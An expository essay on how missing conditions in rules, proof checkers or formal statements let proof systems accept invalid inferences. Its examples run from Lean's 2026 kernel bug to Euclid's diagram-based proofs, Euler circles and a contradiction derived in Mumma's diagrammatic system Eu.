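# Specification gaps in formal proof systems that certify invalid inferences

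## Derivation, truth and the conditions that connect them

In July 2026, Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, and Openwall (2026) reported that Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether to accept a proof.

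In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, people or AI systems write proofs and the machine checks them. All such programs rely on an idea from mathematical logic, that sentences can be derived from other sentences by rules exact enough to follow without judgement. The rules are meant never to lead from truths to a falsehood. That they never do is a mathematical claim, which can be false, and if it is, the machine still accepts proofs exactly as before. A specification gap is a needed condition missing from the rules, from the program that checks proofs against them, or from the formal statement of the claim being proved. Any of these omissions can result in a false claim being accepted as proved.

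### Formal systems and their models

A *formal system* is a language with axioms and rules of inference, all stated so exactly that a machine could check each step. Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for the whole numbers, has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus an axiom for each instance of mathematical induction. Having infinitely many axioms is allowed because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a machine only has to be able to tell whether a given sentence is one of them.

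A *derivation* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. For example, one rule derives "the match is off" from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains". A reader can check this step without knowing what rain is.

Truth is defined relative to a *model*, a structure in which each sentence of a formal language is either true or false. A model of some premises is one in which they are all true. For example, the whole numbers are a model of "for every number there is a larger one", but the numbers from 1 to 10 are not, because none of them is larger than 10.

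A proof system is *sound* if every statement its rules derive from a set of premises is true in every model of those premises. For example, the rule "from 'A and B', infer A" is sound, but the rule "from 'A or B', infer A" is unsound because B may be true while A is false.

A system is *consistent* if there is no sentence A for which both A and its negation, not-A, can be derived. A system whose only axiom is "7 is even", with no other facts about numbers, is consistent, even though the axiom is false.

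A *side condition* is the part of a rule that restricts when it may be applied. Mathematicians obey one whenever they write "let n be a natural number", show that n has some property, and conclude that every natural number has it. This step is valid only if they assumed nothing special about n, so the formal rule requires that n not occur in the premises or remain in the general conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) quotes the logician Charles Peirce, who described a rule as "a permission under strictly defined conditions".

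Logicians prove soundness one rule at a time. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) assumes that the conclusion of every shorter derivation is true in every model of its premises, then checks that the last rule applied preserves this property. Most rules take a line or two to check, but the check for the "every number" rule depends on the side condition. Suppose the premises yield "n has property P" and none of them mentions n. In any model of the premises, the name n can be reassigned to any other object. The premises stay true because they do not contain n, so "n has property P" is also true of the new object. Since this holds for every object in the model, "everything has property P" is true.

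The soundness argument for universal generalization fails without the condition that the generalized variable not occur free in any premise. If one of the premises is "n is even", making n refer to another object can make that premise false, and the argument then establishes nothing about the new object. The rule can still be applied without the condition, and it then derives "every number is even" from "n is even".

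### One contradiction proves everything

In classical logic, a system that proves a contradiction can prove every sentence. Suppose the rules have given both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence. Assume not-B. Since A and not-A have already been derived, there is a contradiction under this assumption, so proof by contradiction gives not-not-B. Eliminating the double negation gives B.

In most logics, any sentence can be derived from a contradiction. Logicians call this inference *ex falso quodlibet*, or explosion. A system that allows it is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it cannot derive. Some logicians dislike the inference because the conclusion may have nothing to do with the contradiction, and they have built "paraconsistent" logics that block it. The logics of the main proof assistants allow it. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe the July bug as a way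 to get the kernel to accept a proof of False "or any other theorem". The last phrase is redundant, because a proof of False can be used to prove any statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

### Consistent and still wrong

A system can prove false statements even if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. The axiom "7 is even" shows this in a system with very little content, but it can also happen in a richer one.

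Logicians can code derivations in Peano arithmetic (F) as numbers and so write a sentence of arithmetic, Cons(F), that is true exactly when F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove Cons(F) if F is consistent. Adding the negation of Cons(F) to F as a new axiom then produces a consistent system, because if the enlarged system contained a contradiction, F alone would refute the new axiom and so prove Cons(F). The enlarged system is consistent but proves a false statement, that F is inconsistent.

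The false sentence is "there is a number that codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in F". However many numbers one tested, none would code such a derivation, and none would be a counterexample to the enlarged system's consistency. The enlarged system is consistent but not *1-consistent*. A system is 1-consistent if, roughly, it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that...", which is a stronger requirement than consistency.

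Here the fault lies in an axiom, and the rules are sound. A system with an unsound rule can also be consistent. For example, pure logic, which has no axioms about numbers or anything else, stays consistent when the side condition is removed from the "every number" rule. Each rule, including the altered one, preserves truth in a structure containing just one object, where "n has property P" and "everything has property P" are equivalent, and a contradiction is not true in any structure. Someone who tested this logic for contradictions would find none and might release it. But once the axioms of arithmetic are added, the altered rule lets one derive "everything equals 0" from 0 = 0, and so 1 = 0. Arithmetic also proves that 1 is not 0, so every statement becomes provable.

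### A missing axiom and a missing condition

Omitting an axiom and omitting a condition look similar on the page, since both leave out a necessary line, but they have opposite effects.

Robinson arithmetic is a weak system obtained from Peano arithmetic by removing the induction axioms and making a small adjustment. It can prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on for any particular number, but not that 0 + x = x for *every* x, because that requires induction. Removing induction therefore makes a true statement unprovable, but the remaining theorems are all still true. A system that cannot prove some truths in its own language is called incomplete. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system with enough arithmetic is incomplete, and mathematicians accept this limitation.

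A side condition only blocks inference steps, so removing it can only add theorems. If the condition was needed, some of the new theorems do not follow from the premises. An axiom can lack a needed condition with the same effect. For example, "x/x = 1 for every x" is too strong without "provided x is not 0".

A missing axiom is also easier to notice than a missing condition, because it causes a proof that ought to work to fail. A missing condition makes proofs easier, and people trying to prove a theorem rarely question that.

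### Treating different things as the same

Many of the necessary conditions concern sameness. Mathematicians often treat distinct objects as interchangeable, such as 1/2 and 2/4, the times 13:00 and 1 p.m., or two drawings of "the same" triangle. They do this with an *equivalence relation*, which sorts objects into classes whose members count as the same. Logicians write x ~ y for "x is equivalent to y". The relation must satisfy three requirements for all x, y and z: x ~ x; if x ~ y, then y ~ x; and if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.

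Two fractions with whole-number numerators and nonzero whole-number denominators are equivalent, written a/b ~ c/d, when a × d = b × c. So 1/2 ~ 2/4, because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2. Suppose a formal system treats equivalent fractions as equal and has a rule that combines two fractions by adding their numerators and adding their denominators. The system can then derive a false equation in four steps.

1. 1/2 = 2/4.
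2. Combining 1/2 with 1/1 gives 2/3.
3. Combining 2/4 with 1/1 gives 3/5.
4. Steps 2 and 3 combine equal things with the same thing, so the results are equal: 2/3 = 3/5.

Cross-multiplying turns the last line into 10 = 9, and subtracting 9 from both sides gives 1 = 0. Any system that contains ordinary arithmetic can then prove any statement.

The rule and the relation each work on their own. A basketball player who makes 1 shot out of 2, and then 1 out of 1, has made 2 out of 3, so adding tops and bottoms is the right rule for tallies. A scorer who treats 1 out of 2 and 2 out of 4 as different tallies can use this rule without contradiction. The contradiction arises only when the rule is combined with the decision to treat the two as equal.

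The missing requirement is that the rule be *well-defined*: it must give equivalent results when applied to equivalent inputs. For a rule R with one input,

if x ~ y, then R(x) ~ R(y).

If R takes two inputs, then x ~ x′ and y ~ y′ must together imply R(x, y) ~ R(x′, y′). Similarly, if x ~ y, a property must hold for x exactly when it holds for y. "Has an even numerator" fails this condition because 2/4 ~ 1/2, but only 2/4 has an even numerator.

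Ordinary addition of fractions passes. The sum of a/b and c/d is (a × d + b × c)/(b × d). Suppose a/b ~ a′/b′, so that a × b′ = a′ × b. Replacing a/b by a′/b′ changes the sum to (a′ × d + b′ × c)/(b′ × d). Cross-multiplying the two sums gives a × b′ × d² + b × b′ × c × d on one side and a′ × b × d² + b × b′ × c × d on the other. The second terms are identical and the first terms are equal by assumption, so the sums are equivalent. The same argument applies when c/d is replaced by an equivalent fraction.

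The condition matters because the equals sign permits substitution. The *Classical Logic* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard rule that once a = b is proved, b may replace a in any sentence. Everyday language does not always allow this. If Harry and Donald are the same man, Dick may still know that Harry is wicked without knowing that Donald is. Logicians call such contexts "opaque", and the standard formal language assumes that it has none. Declaring 1/2 and 2/4 equal therefore permits substitution everywhere, including inside rules added later, and each of those rules has to meet the condition.

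Lean enforces the test at one important point, the definition of functions on equivalence classes. Quot.sound, one of the three axioms that the Lean reference manual lists as standard and benign, makes the classes of equivalent objects equal. Anyone who defines a function on the classes in terms of their members must therefore prove that equivalent members give equal results. No such proof exists for "add tops and add bottoms", so Lean rejects the definition.

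An equivalence that is too coarse treats things as the same when the rules distinguish them, which leads to falsehoods, as with the tallies. The same problem can arise in a compiler. When the compiler for the programming language Pony compares two types, it can return to a comparison it has already begun, which it then accepts without checking further. According to Pony's *round and round* (2026), the first draft of a bug fix recognised repeated comparisons by printing the types and comparing the text. But type parameters from two different methods can both be named B, and they print identically. The draft could therefore have mistaken a new comparison for a repeated one and accepted it without checking it.

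An equivalence can also be too fine. If only identical pairs count as the same fraction, every rule is well-defined, even "add tops and add bottoms". But then the system cannot prove 1/2 = 2/4, and a theorem about one does not carry over to the other. This fault is milder because it only leaves some truths unprovable, unless the system also takes any two non-equivalent pairs to have different values. In that case, it can also prove falsehoods such as 1/2 ≠ 2/4.

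### Rules, checkers and statements

A *rule gap* is a specification gap in the written rules that makes the system itself unsound. The fraction system has one. Its rules permit all four steps in the derivation of 2/3 = 3/5, so a machine that followed them perfectly would accept the result.

A *checker gap* is a check that the written rules require but the checking program omits. Lean's July bug was a checker gap. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, called it "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory" in an analysis excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

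A *statement gap* is a difference between what a formal statement means and what its authors or readers think it means. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and formalises this as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof that it does so is valid.

If a checker that applied the written rules without error would reject a proof that the real checker accepts, the real checker has a gap. If it would accept a proof of a sentence that does not follow from the premises, the gap is in the rules. If the formal sentence does follow but people have misread it, checking the proof will not correct the misreading. The Lean manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. The strictest procedure in the manual runs a proof through several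 independently written kernels. Even then, the user has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that whoever wrote the statement made no mistake.

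## Inferences read off figures in Euclid and in Euler's circles

Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from about 300 BC, was the standard of strict proof for some two thousand years. Euclid derives geometry from definitions, five postulates about lines, circles and angles, and five "common notions" such as "the whole is greater than the part". A figure accompanies each proof, and some steps are justified only by the figure. Anyone who accepts such a step is using an unwritten rule of inference, roughly "if the figure shows it, it is true". This rule hides a missing axiom in Euclid's first proof and a missing condition in a later, notorious argument whose conclusion is false.

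### The circles in Proposition I.1

Proposition 1 of Book I (I.1) shows how to build an equilateral triangle on a given segment AB. Euclid draws the circle around A that passes through B and the circle around B that passes through A, and takes C to be a point where they cross. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second, so all three sides are equal. But Euclid cites nothing to show that the circles cross, although they plainly do in the figure.

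The postulates do not guarantee a crossing, because they hold in a model where the circles miss each other. The only points in this model are those whose two coordinates are rational (fractions of whole numbers), and a line or circle consists of the rational points on it. Any two points still have a line through them, any segment can still be extended, and any point still has a circle around it through any other point. The parallel postulate, which gives a condition for two lines to meet, also holds, because finding where two such lines meet takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which never produce an irrational number from rational ones.

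Let A be (0, 0) and B be (1, 0). The circles have the equations x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives x = 1/2, so y² = 3/4. The apex would need height √3/2, which is irrational, so this plane has no such point, and the circles pass through each other without sharing one. Proposition I.1 is false in this model and therefore does not follow from the postulates.

Euclid's argument that the circles cross becomes valid with an added axiom, which states that if a circle has one point inside a second circle and one point outside it, the two circles share a point. This axiom is false in the rational plane. The proposition is true in the ordinary plane, so trusting the figure led nobody to a false belief.

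### A proof that every triangle is isosceles

A triangle is isosceles if two of its sides are equal. The following argument seems to prove that every triangle ABC is isosceles, with AB = AC.

In triangle ABC, suppose the bisector of angle A and the perpendicular bisector of BC coincide or are parallel. Then the bisector of angle A is perpendicular to BC, so AB = AC. Otherwise, the two bisectors meet at a single point O. The perpendiculars from O to lines AB and AC meet those lines at F and E, respectively.

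1. The right-angled triangles AFO and AEO have equal angles at A and share the side AO. They are therefore congruent, so AF = AE and OF = OE.
2. O lies on the perpendicular through the midpoint of BC, so OB = OC.
3. The right-angled triangles OFB and OEC have equal longest sides, by step 2, and another pair of equal sides, by step 1. They are congruent, so FB = EC.
4. AB = AF + FB and AC = AE + EC, so AB = AC.

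Step 4 fails for the triangle with A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3), where AB is 4 and AC is 3. Here O is (3.5, 3.5), F is (3.5, 0) and E is (0, 3.5). The first three steps are correct, since AF and AE are both 3.5, and FB and EC are both 0.5. But F lies between A and B, while E lies beyond C. So AB is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, as step 4 requires, but AC is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, where step 4 adds the two lengths instead of subtracting.

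The equation AC = AE + EC requires E to lie between A and C, and AB = AF + FB requires F to lie between A and B. Whenever AB and AC differ, exactly one of the two conditions fails. The usual sketch places O inside the triangle with a foot on each side, so a reader who trusts it will not notice that these conditions are missing.

An added axiom repairs the proof of I.1, but none can repair this argument, because its conclusion is false. A system that allowed the step AC = AE + EC for any point E on the line AC would have a rule gap, and for this triangle it would prove 4 = 3.

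### Axioms for order and continuity

According to *Proof-checking Euclid* (Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk, 2017), the *Elements* has no axioms for betweenness, so Euclid could not prove that one point lies between two others, and he omitted such proofs wherever they were needed. Moritz Pasch began to fill this gap in 1882. Pasch's axiom states that a line entering a triangle through one side must leave through another side or a corner. This holds only in a plane, and in 1889 Giuseppe Peano published two variants that also hold in space.

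In 1899 David Hilbert adopted betweenness and Pasch's axiom in his axioms for geometry. He added an axiom of continuity that goes back to Archimedes, under which copies of a short segment, laid end to end, eventually pass the end of any longer segment. In 1900 he added a second continuity axiom, under which no further points can be added without breaking the other axioms. Together the two ensure that lines have no missing points. The second is a statement about models of the other axioms, and it cannot be expressed in first-order logic, the standard formal language in which variables stand only for individual objects.

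Alfred Tarski's 1927 system stays within first-order logic. Its only objects are points, and it has two basic relations, "b lies between a and c" and "a and b are as far apart as c and d". For figures that ruler and compass can produce, one continuity axiom is enough, namely that a line through a point inside a circle meets the circle. For the full plane, Tarski replaced it with an infinite family of axioms. Under these axioms, if two formulas pick out two sets of points on a ray, and every point of the first set comes before every point of the second, then some point separates the sets.

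In any of these systems the isosceles argument stops at step 4, because nobody can derive that both feet lie between the corners. The drawback is that proofs no longer resemble Euclid's, since a step that a reader of the *Elements* sees at a glance may take a dozen lines about betweenness.

### What Euclid took from a figure

Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008), in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, point out that mathematicians in different cultures read and wrote proofs like Euclid's for two thousand years with little dispute about correctness, and without accepting false theorems such as the claim that all triangles are isosceles. If readers had been free to believe whatever a figure showed, such theorems should have been accepted and geometers should have disagreed about which steps were allowed.

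The philosopher Ken Manders explained this in a paper written in 1995 and published in 2008. He distinguished a figure's *co-exact* properties, which survive small changes to the figure, from its *exact* properties, which fail at the slightest change. A point lying inside a circle and one angle containing another are co-exact properties, while the equality of two lengths is exact. According to Manders, Euclid read only co-exact properties from figures and argued for every exact one in the text.

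Proposition I.16 shows what Euclid proves in words and what he reads off the figure. In a triangle ABC, extend the side BC beyond C to D. Euclid claims that the outer angle ACD is greater than the triangle's angle at A. Let E be the midpoint of AC, and extend BE by its own length to F. The triangles ABE and CFE are congruent, since they have two pairs of equal sides and equal angles at E, so the angle BAE equals the angle ECF. The last step is that ACD is greater than ECF because ACD contains ECF. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, only this last step depends on the figure. Moving the line CF slightly would make BAE and ECF unequal, so Euclid proves their equality in words, but ECF would still lie inside ACD.

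Older copies of the *Elements* fit this account. Avigad and colleagues cite a comparison of editions that found early figures often show a parallelogram as a rectangle or even a square. Readers who took lengths or angles from such figures would often have drawn false conclusions.

Manders's distinction does not by itself rule out the isosceles argument, however. Whether E lies between A and C is co-exact, and the argument relies on a badly drawn figure that shows it incorrectly. Geometers therefore also had to draw with reasonable care, which Manders calls diagram discipline. In the triangle with sides 3 and 4, a careful drawing puts O well outside and exposes the mistake. With sides of 3 and 3.01, E would lie only 0.005 beyond C, and no hand-drawn figure would settle the question.

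Even a perfect drawing shows only one triangle, and co-exact properties can differ from one triangle to the next. In a triangle with base from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and apex (1, 2), the perpendicular from the apex meets the base at (1, 0) and cuts the triangle into two right-angled triangles with areas 1 and 3, which add up to 4. If the apex is at (5, 2) instead, the perpendicular falls outside the triangle, at (5, 0), and the area is the difference between the areas of two right-angled triangles, 5 − 1 = 4. The formula "half the base times the height" is right in both cases, but a proof that adds the two pieces covers only the first. Whether the foot of the perpendicular lies on the base is a co-exact property, since moving either apex slightly does not change it.

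Avigad and colleagues give an example in which the same sketch supports one inference but not another. Points a and b lie on a line L, and points c and d lie on opposite sides of L. The line through c and d crosses L at a point e. Point e must lie between c and d, because they are on opposite sides of L, but it need not lie between a and b. The obvious sketch, a simple cross, puts e between a and b, but both could lie to the left of e. Apart from its labels, the sketch looks the same after a quarter turn, so a reader can tell which inference is valid only from the instructions for drawing it.

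### System E

Two earlier formal systems approached this problem using diagrams. Nathaniel Miller's FG works through every possible arrangement, while John Mumma's Eu allows only the features that the construction guarantees. The system E of Avigad and colleagues follows Eu on this point but contains no pictures. A "diagram" in E is a list of the facts that the construction steps guarantee and those that follow directly from them.

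E has two kinds of statement, matching Manders's distinction. Diagrammatic statements concern position, such as whether a point is on a line, between two points or inside a circle, whether two points are on the same side of a line, or whether two circles cross. Metric statements compare or add lengths, angles and areas. Construction rules introduce new points, lines and circles, often under a condition. For instance, a proof may introduce a point where two circles intersect only if the circles are already known to cross.

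E has a rule for showing that the circles in I.1 cross. Two circles cross if a point a lies on the first and inside the second, and a point b lies inside the first and on the second. The ends of Euclid's segment meet this condition, since each is the centre of one circle and lies on the other.

"Transfer" rules link the two kinds of statement. Under the first, if b lies between a and c, then the length ab plus the length bc equals the length ac. The isosceles argument uses this equation but omits the condition that b lies between a and c. A proof in the system E cannot apply the rule to points A, E and C in the triangle with sides 3 and 4, because nothing in the construction places E between A and C.

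In E, a direct inference from the listed facts may chain rules together, or run a rule backwards from a failed conclusion to a failed premise, but it may not split into cases. Avigad and colleagues excluded case splits because Euclid usually writes out the cases when a proof needs them. Where he does not, a proof in E must include cases that are missing from his text. Proposition I.35, for example, states that two parallelograms that share a base and lie between the same parallel lines have equal areas. Euclid's proof covers only one of three possible arrangements. The commentator Proclus supplied missing cases in the fifth century.

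Avigad and colleagues proved that a statement in E's language has a proof in E exactly when it is true in every plane whose coordinates come from an ordered number system in which every non-negative number has a square root. The real numbers are such a system, but the rational numbers are not, since they lack √3. Soundness, one half of the theorem, means that no rule of E is missing a condition needed to prevent false conclusions in these planes. Avigad and colleagues call this half straightforward and do not write out a proof. To prove the other half, completeness, they translate proofs from Tarski's system into E, but their argument leaves out statements about areas.

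E can neither prove nor refute that some equilateral triangle has an angle divided into three equal parts. The real plane contains such a triangle, but ruler and compass cannot divide the angle this way.

### Checking Book I by machine

Beeson and colleagues set out to give every proposition in Book I a proof that a computer could check. They chose axioms close to Euclid's, added axioms for betweenness and for circles, and wrote each proof as a list of lines. Each line contains a formula and, where needed, the axiom, definition or earlier theorem that justifies it. Scripts then translated the lists for HOL Light and Coq, and both proof assistants accepted them. Book I has 48 propositions, but the project needed 235 theorems. About seventy of these come before Euclid's first proposition and concern matters such as the order of four points on a line.

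Much of the extra work proves what Euclid took from the figure: that a point exists, that it differs from another, that it lies between two others or on a particular side of a line, or that three points are not collinear. I.1 has a second such gap. A, B and C form a triangle only if they are not collinear, and the second half of the formal proof shows that they are not. If they were, one of them would lie between the other two, and part of a segment would be as long as the whole.

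Some proofs could not be repaired. To halve an angle (Proposition I.9), Euclid marks equal lengths on its two sides, joins the ends, builds an equilateral triangle on the joining segment, and connects the corner of the angle to the new apex. If the angle is 60 degrees, the new apex may fall on the corner, leaving no line to draw. Building the triangle on the other side would help, but I.1, the proposition used to build it, includes no way to choose the side. No postulate confines Book I to a plane, either. In space Euclid's "circles" are spheres, which share infinitely many points, so the new apex need not lie in the plane of the angle. Beeson and colleagues reversed Euclid's order, first proving that one can halve a segment, with an argument from Haragauri Gupta's 1965 thesis, and then using that result to halve the angle.

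Euclid's proof of I.9, which bisects an angle, has been called "fatally flawed". Avigad and colleagues think it only needs a few more words. In E, their formal system for plane geometry, one can choose on which side of a line two circles meet, so it remains only to show that the apex of the equilateral triangle Euclid constructs falls inside the angle. The two sides disagree because they attribute different unstated axioms to Euclid, and the text of the *Elements* does not settle which is right.

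The gap in Proposition I.7 is harder to excuse. Given two triangles on the same base and on the same side of it, with matching sides equal, Euclid claims that their third corners coincide. The claim needs the same-side condition, because otherwise one could flip a triangle across the base or rotate it out of the plane. Yet Euclid neither defines "same side" nor uses the condition in the proof. Beeson and colleagues could prove I.7 only after constructing perpendiculars, which Euclid does in I.12.

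Several of Euclid's proofs in Book I are flawed because they rely on figures, but all the book's propositions are true in the plane. This is what one would expect if Manders is right about how carefully geometers used figures.

The modern axioms also lacked a condition they needed. Euclid calls two figures "equal" when, in modern terms, they have the same area, and Beeson and colleagues wrote axioms for cutting and pasting such figures. One let them paste two triangles along a shared side AC into a quadrilateral ABCD if B and D were on opposite sides of AC. Another let them conclude that cutting equal triangles off equal quadrilaterals leaves equal remainders. But the pasting axiom also permitted dart-shaped quadrilaterals, in which the diagonal BD runs outside the figure. The triangle to be cut off can then lie outside too, and "removing" it can increase the area, so the two axioms together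 were inconsistent.

Beeson and colleagues discovered this only when they tried to prove, in HOL Light, that their axioms hold in the ordinary coordinate plane. They repaired the pasting axiom by requiring the diagonals to cross, or to meet at A or C. Any proof assistant given the faulty pair of axioms would have accepted proofs that used them.

A proof assistant does not check whether an accepted proof follows Euclid's. Proposition I.6 is that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, and Lean accepts a proof that reflects the triangle onto itself and uses none of Euclid's steps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents Pistis, a program that tests Euclid's own arguments in Lean, using the axioms of E. Pistis gives each assertion in Euclid's text its own formal step. When it cannot prove a step, it tries to prove the opposite or find a counterexample.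 In I.6, for example, Euclid supposes that the two sides are unequal and continues "let AB be greater", without mentioning that AC might be greater. The formal proof has to show that the two cases are symmetrical. Across 92 propositions from Books I to III, Mao and colleagues found at least 52 gaps, including two places where the English translation cites the wrong proposition.

### Euler's circles and Helly's theorem

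In 1768 Leonhard Euler published a way of using circles to reason about classes. For "all A are B", one draws circle A inside circle B. For "no A is B", one draws them apart, and for "some A is B", one draws them overlapping. If all C are A and all A are B, then C lies inside A and A inside B, and one can see from the drawing that all C are B.

In Euler's figure for "some A is B", part of circle A lies outside circle B. This suggests that some A is not B, although the premise leaves open whether every A is B. Euler dealt with some uncertainties of this kind by drawing several figures. Given "no A is B" and "some C is A", he drew three arrangements and concluded that some C is not B, since this held in all three.

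Comparing every possible drawing is a sensible precaution, but with four classes it can fail. Consider these premises:

- Something belongs to A, B and C.
- Something belongs to A, B and D.
- Something belongs to A, C and D.
- Something belongs to B, C and D.

The premises don't imply that anything belongs to all four sets. If four people each join three of four clubs, and each stays out of a different one, all the premises are true but nobody is in every club.

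Four circles cannot depict a case in which every three of four sets share a member but no member belongs to all four. A circle with its interior is *convex*, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Eduard Helly published a theorem in 1923 which implies that if every three of four convex regions in the plane share a point, then all four do.

To see why, let a be a point in B, C and D, b a point in A, C and D, c a point in A, B and D, and d a point in A, B and C. If one of these points, say d, lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, then d is also in D, because D is convex and contains a, b and c. So d lies in all four regions. Otherwise the points form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Suppose the diagonals are ab and cd. By convexity, ab lies in both C and D, and cd lies in both A and B, so the crossing point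 lies in all four regions.

The theorem needs all four premises. Without the last one, B, C and D could be three circles that overlap in pairs around a small gap, and A a large circle around them all. Every triple that includes A then has a common point, but no point lies in all four.

Every drawing in circles that satisfies all four premises shows an overlap common to all the circles. Someone who checked all the drawings and kept only what they had in common would still conclude that something belongs to A, B, C and D. The rule for reading the figures is unsound because the plane imposes a restriction on circles that does not apply to classes. Euclid's figures avoid this problem because their subject is the plane itself.

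Shapes that are not convex can avoid the restriction, because Helly's theorem does not apply to them. For example, each of four classes can be an L-shaped strip along a different pair of neighbouring sides of a square. Three strips meet at each corner, but no point lies in all four.

John Venn instead changed the rule for reading the diagrams. In his diagrams of 1881, the regions overlap in every possible combination, and an overlap by itself carries no information. Shading a region marks it as empty. Venn used ellipses for four classes because four circles cannot produce all sixteen combinations. Ellipses are convex, so the common overlap still appears on the page, but it does not justify inferring that the four classes share a member. Charles Peirce later added a mark for regions that contain something, and in 1994 Sun-Joo Shin gave diagrams of this kind exact rules and proved the rules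 sound and complete.

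## A missing equivalence in a formal system for Euclid's diagrams

The system E replaces Euclid's figures with lists of facts. John Mumma's earlier system Eu, set out in a 2006 dissertation and several articles, uses the drawings themselves as steps in a proof. Mumma wanted a prover to be able to work from one drawing, as Euclid does, without going through every arrangement a construction might produce. In *On the Inconsistency of Mumma's Eu* (2011), Miller derived a contradiction from Eu's rules. Eu has the same kind of rule gap as the fraction system that proved 2/3 = 3/5. It treats certain diagrams as interchangeable, but its other rules give different results for them.

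### Drawings on a grid

Every Eu diagram lies on a square grid of dots. A filled-in dot is a point. A straight stroke is a segment, a stroke with one arrow is a ray, and a stroke with two arrows is an infinite line. Convex polygons stand for circles, and labels name the objects. A separate list of equations and inequalities, the *metric assertion*, records what a drawing cannot show reliably, such as AB = AC. Eu proves *claims*, most of which have the form "given this diagram and these equations, one can obtain that diagram and those equations".

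One drawing has to stand for many arrangements, so Mumma defined when two drawings carry the same information. The first step is to "complete" each drawing by refining the grid and adding a point wherever two drawn objects cross. Two drawings are equivalent if their completions agree, label by label, on six matters:

- which points lie on which segments, rays and lines
- which points lie to the left and to the right of each
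- which points lie inside, on and outside each circle
- whether two straight objects meet, and whether they do so at a point or along a stretch
- how each straight object cuts or touches each circle
- how the circles cross or touch one another

Mumma meant these to capture a figure's co-exact properties, the ones that stay the same when the figure changes slightly. The list is Miller's restatement, because Mumma's definition is spread over several places in the dissertation.

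A proof in Eu has two stages. In the construction stage the prover draws one complete example of the figure, under rules with very few restrictions. In the demonstration stage the prover builds the figure again, piece by piece, under much stricter "positional" rules. Only features that the second stage reproduces count as general, because a feature of the first drawing might be an accident, like the foot of a perpendicular falling inside a triangle.

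### Four features missing from the definition

Miller found four pairs of drawings that are equivalent under the definition, but applying the same construction step to both drawings in a pair gives results that are not equivalent.

| Difference between the two drawings | Construction step | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A point in line with a segment lies beyond one end of it, or beyond the other | Extend the segment to a ray | The point is on the ray in only one drawing |
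| Points lie around a circle in different orders | Join two of them | A third point is to the left of the new segment in one drawing and to the right in the other |
| A segment outside a circle points at the circle, or past it | Extend the segment to a ray | The ray crosses the circle in only one drawing |
| A ray leaves a line on one side, or on the other | Add a point to the ray | The new point is to the left of the line in one drawing and to the right in the other |

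The definition misses the first difference because a point in line with a segment is on neither side of it. It misses the second because it has no clause about order along a circle. It misses the third because completing a drawing adds points only where drawn objects cross, not where they would cross if extended. It misses the fourth because the arrow at the end of a ray is not a point.

Eu's construction rules are therefore not well-defined on classes of equivalent diagrams. For the first three pairs, the steps are legal in the construction stage, but the positional rules do not allow them directly. Miller's next pair passes both stages, so the strict second stage does not catch every problem of this kind.

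### Deriving the contradiction

Someone could add the four missing features to the definition, so Miller chose a pair of drawings that even an improved definition should equate. The two belong together because the points and lines divide both drawings in the same way, and each point lies on the same side of each segment in both. Miller's drawings have five labels each, but the fault also appears in a smaller pair.

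Two diagrams on a grid from (0, 0) to (6, 6) each have A at (1, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (3, 0), with segments AB and AC. In the first diagram, a ray from C runs up and to the left through (2, 2). In the second, it runs up and to the right through (4, 2). In both diagrams, C is to the right of AB, B is above AC, A and B are to the left of the ray, and AB does not reach the ray. The two diagrams are equivalent by Mumma's definition.

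But when extended upwards, AB hits the ray at (1, 4) in the first diagram and misses it in the second. The contradiction follows in six steps.

1. Assume the first diagram.
2. Replace it by the second. Eu has a substitution rule that permits this for any two equivalent diagrams.
3. Extend AB to a ray in each diagram. The positional rule for extensions requires every other straight object to meet AB or to belong to a convex chain that meets it. AC meets AB at A, and the ray from C continues the chain, so the rule applies to both. The proof now contains two diagrams with the same labels, one in which the two rays cross and one in which they do not.
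4. Turn this clash into ⊥, Eu's symbol for a contradiction. This proves the claim "given the first diagram, ⊥".
5. The first diagram contains no circles, and Eu has a rule under which every diagram without circles is provable with no premises. So the first diagram is provable.
6. Apply modus ponens, the rule that derives Q from P and "if P then Q". The result is a proof of ⊥ with no premises left.

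Step 4 needs a separate argument because Eu derives ⊥ from metric assertions, while the clash is between diagrams. Miller's argument starts with four points on a line, in the order y1, y2, y3, y4. The prover erases y2 to get one smaller diagram, erases y3 to get another, and then recombines the two. In the result, y2 could come before y3, coincide with it or come after it, and the combination rule lets the prover keep one of these cases if all the others lead to a contradiction. Because the proof already contains two clashing diagrams, every case leads to a contradiction, including the true one. The prover can therefore reject the true case and keep the one in which y3 comes before y2. The original diagram gives y1y2 < y1y3 and the recombined one gives y1y3 < y1y2. Together they give y1y2 < y1y2, from which Eu derives ⊥.

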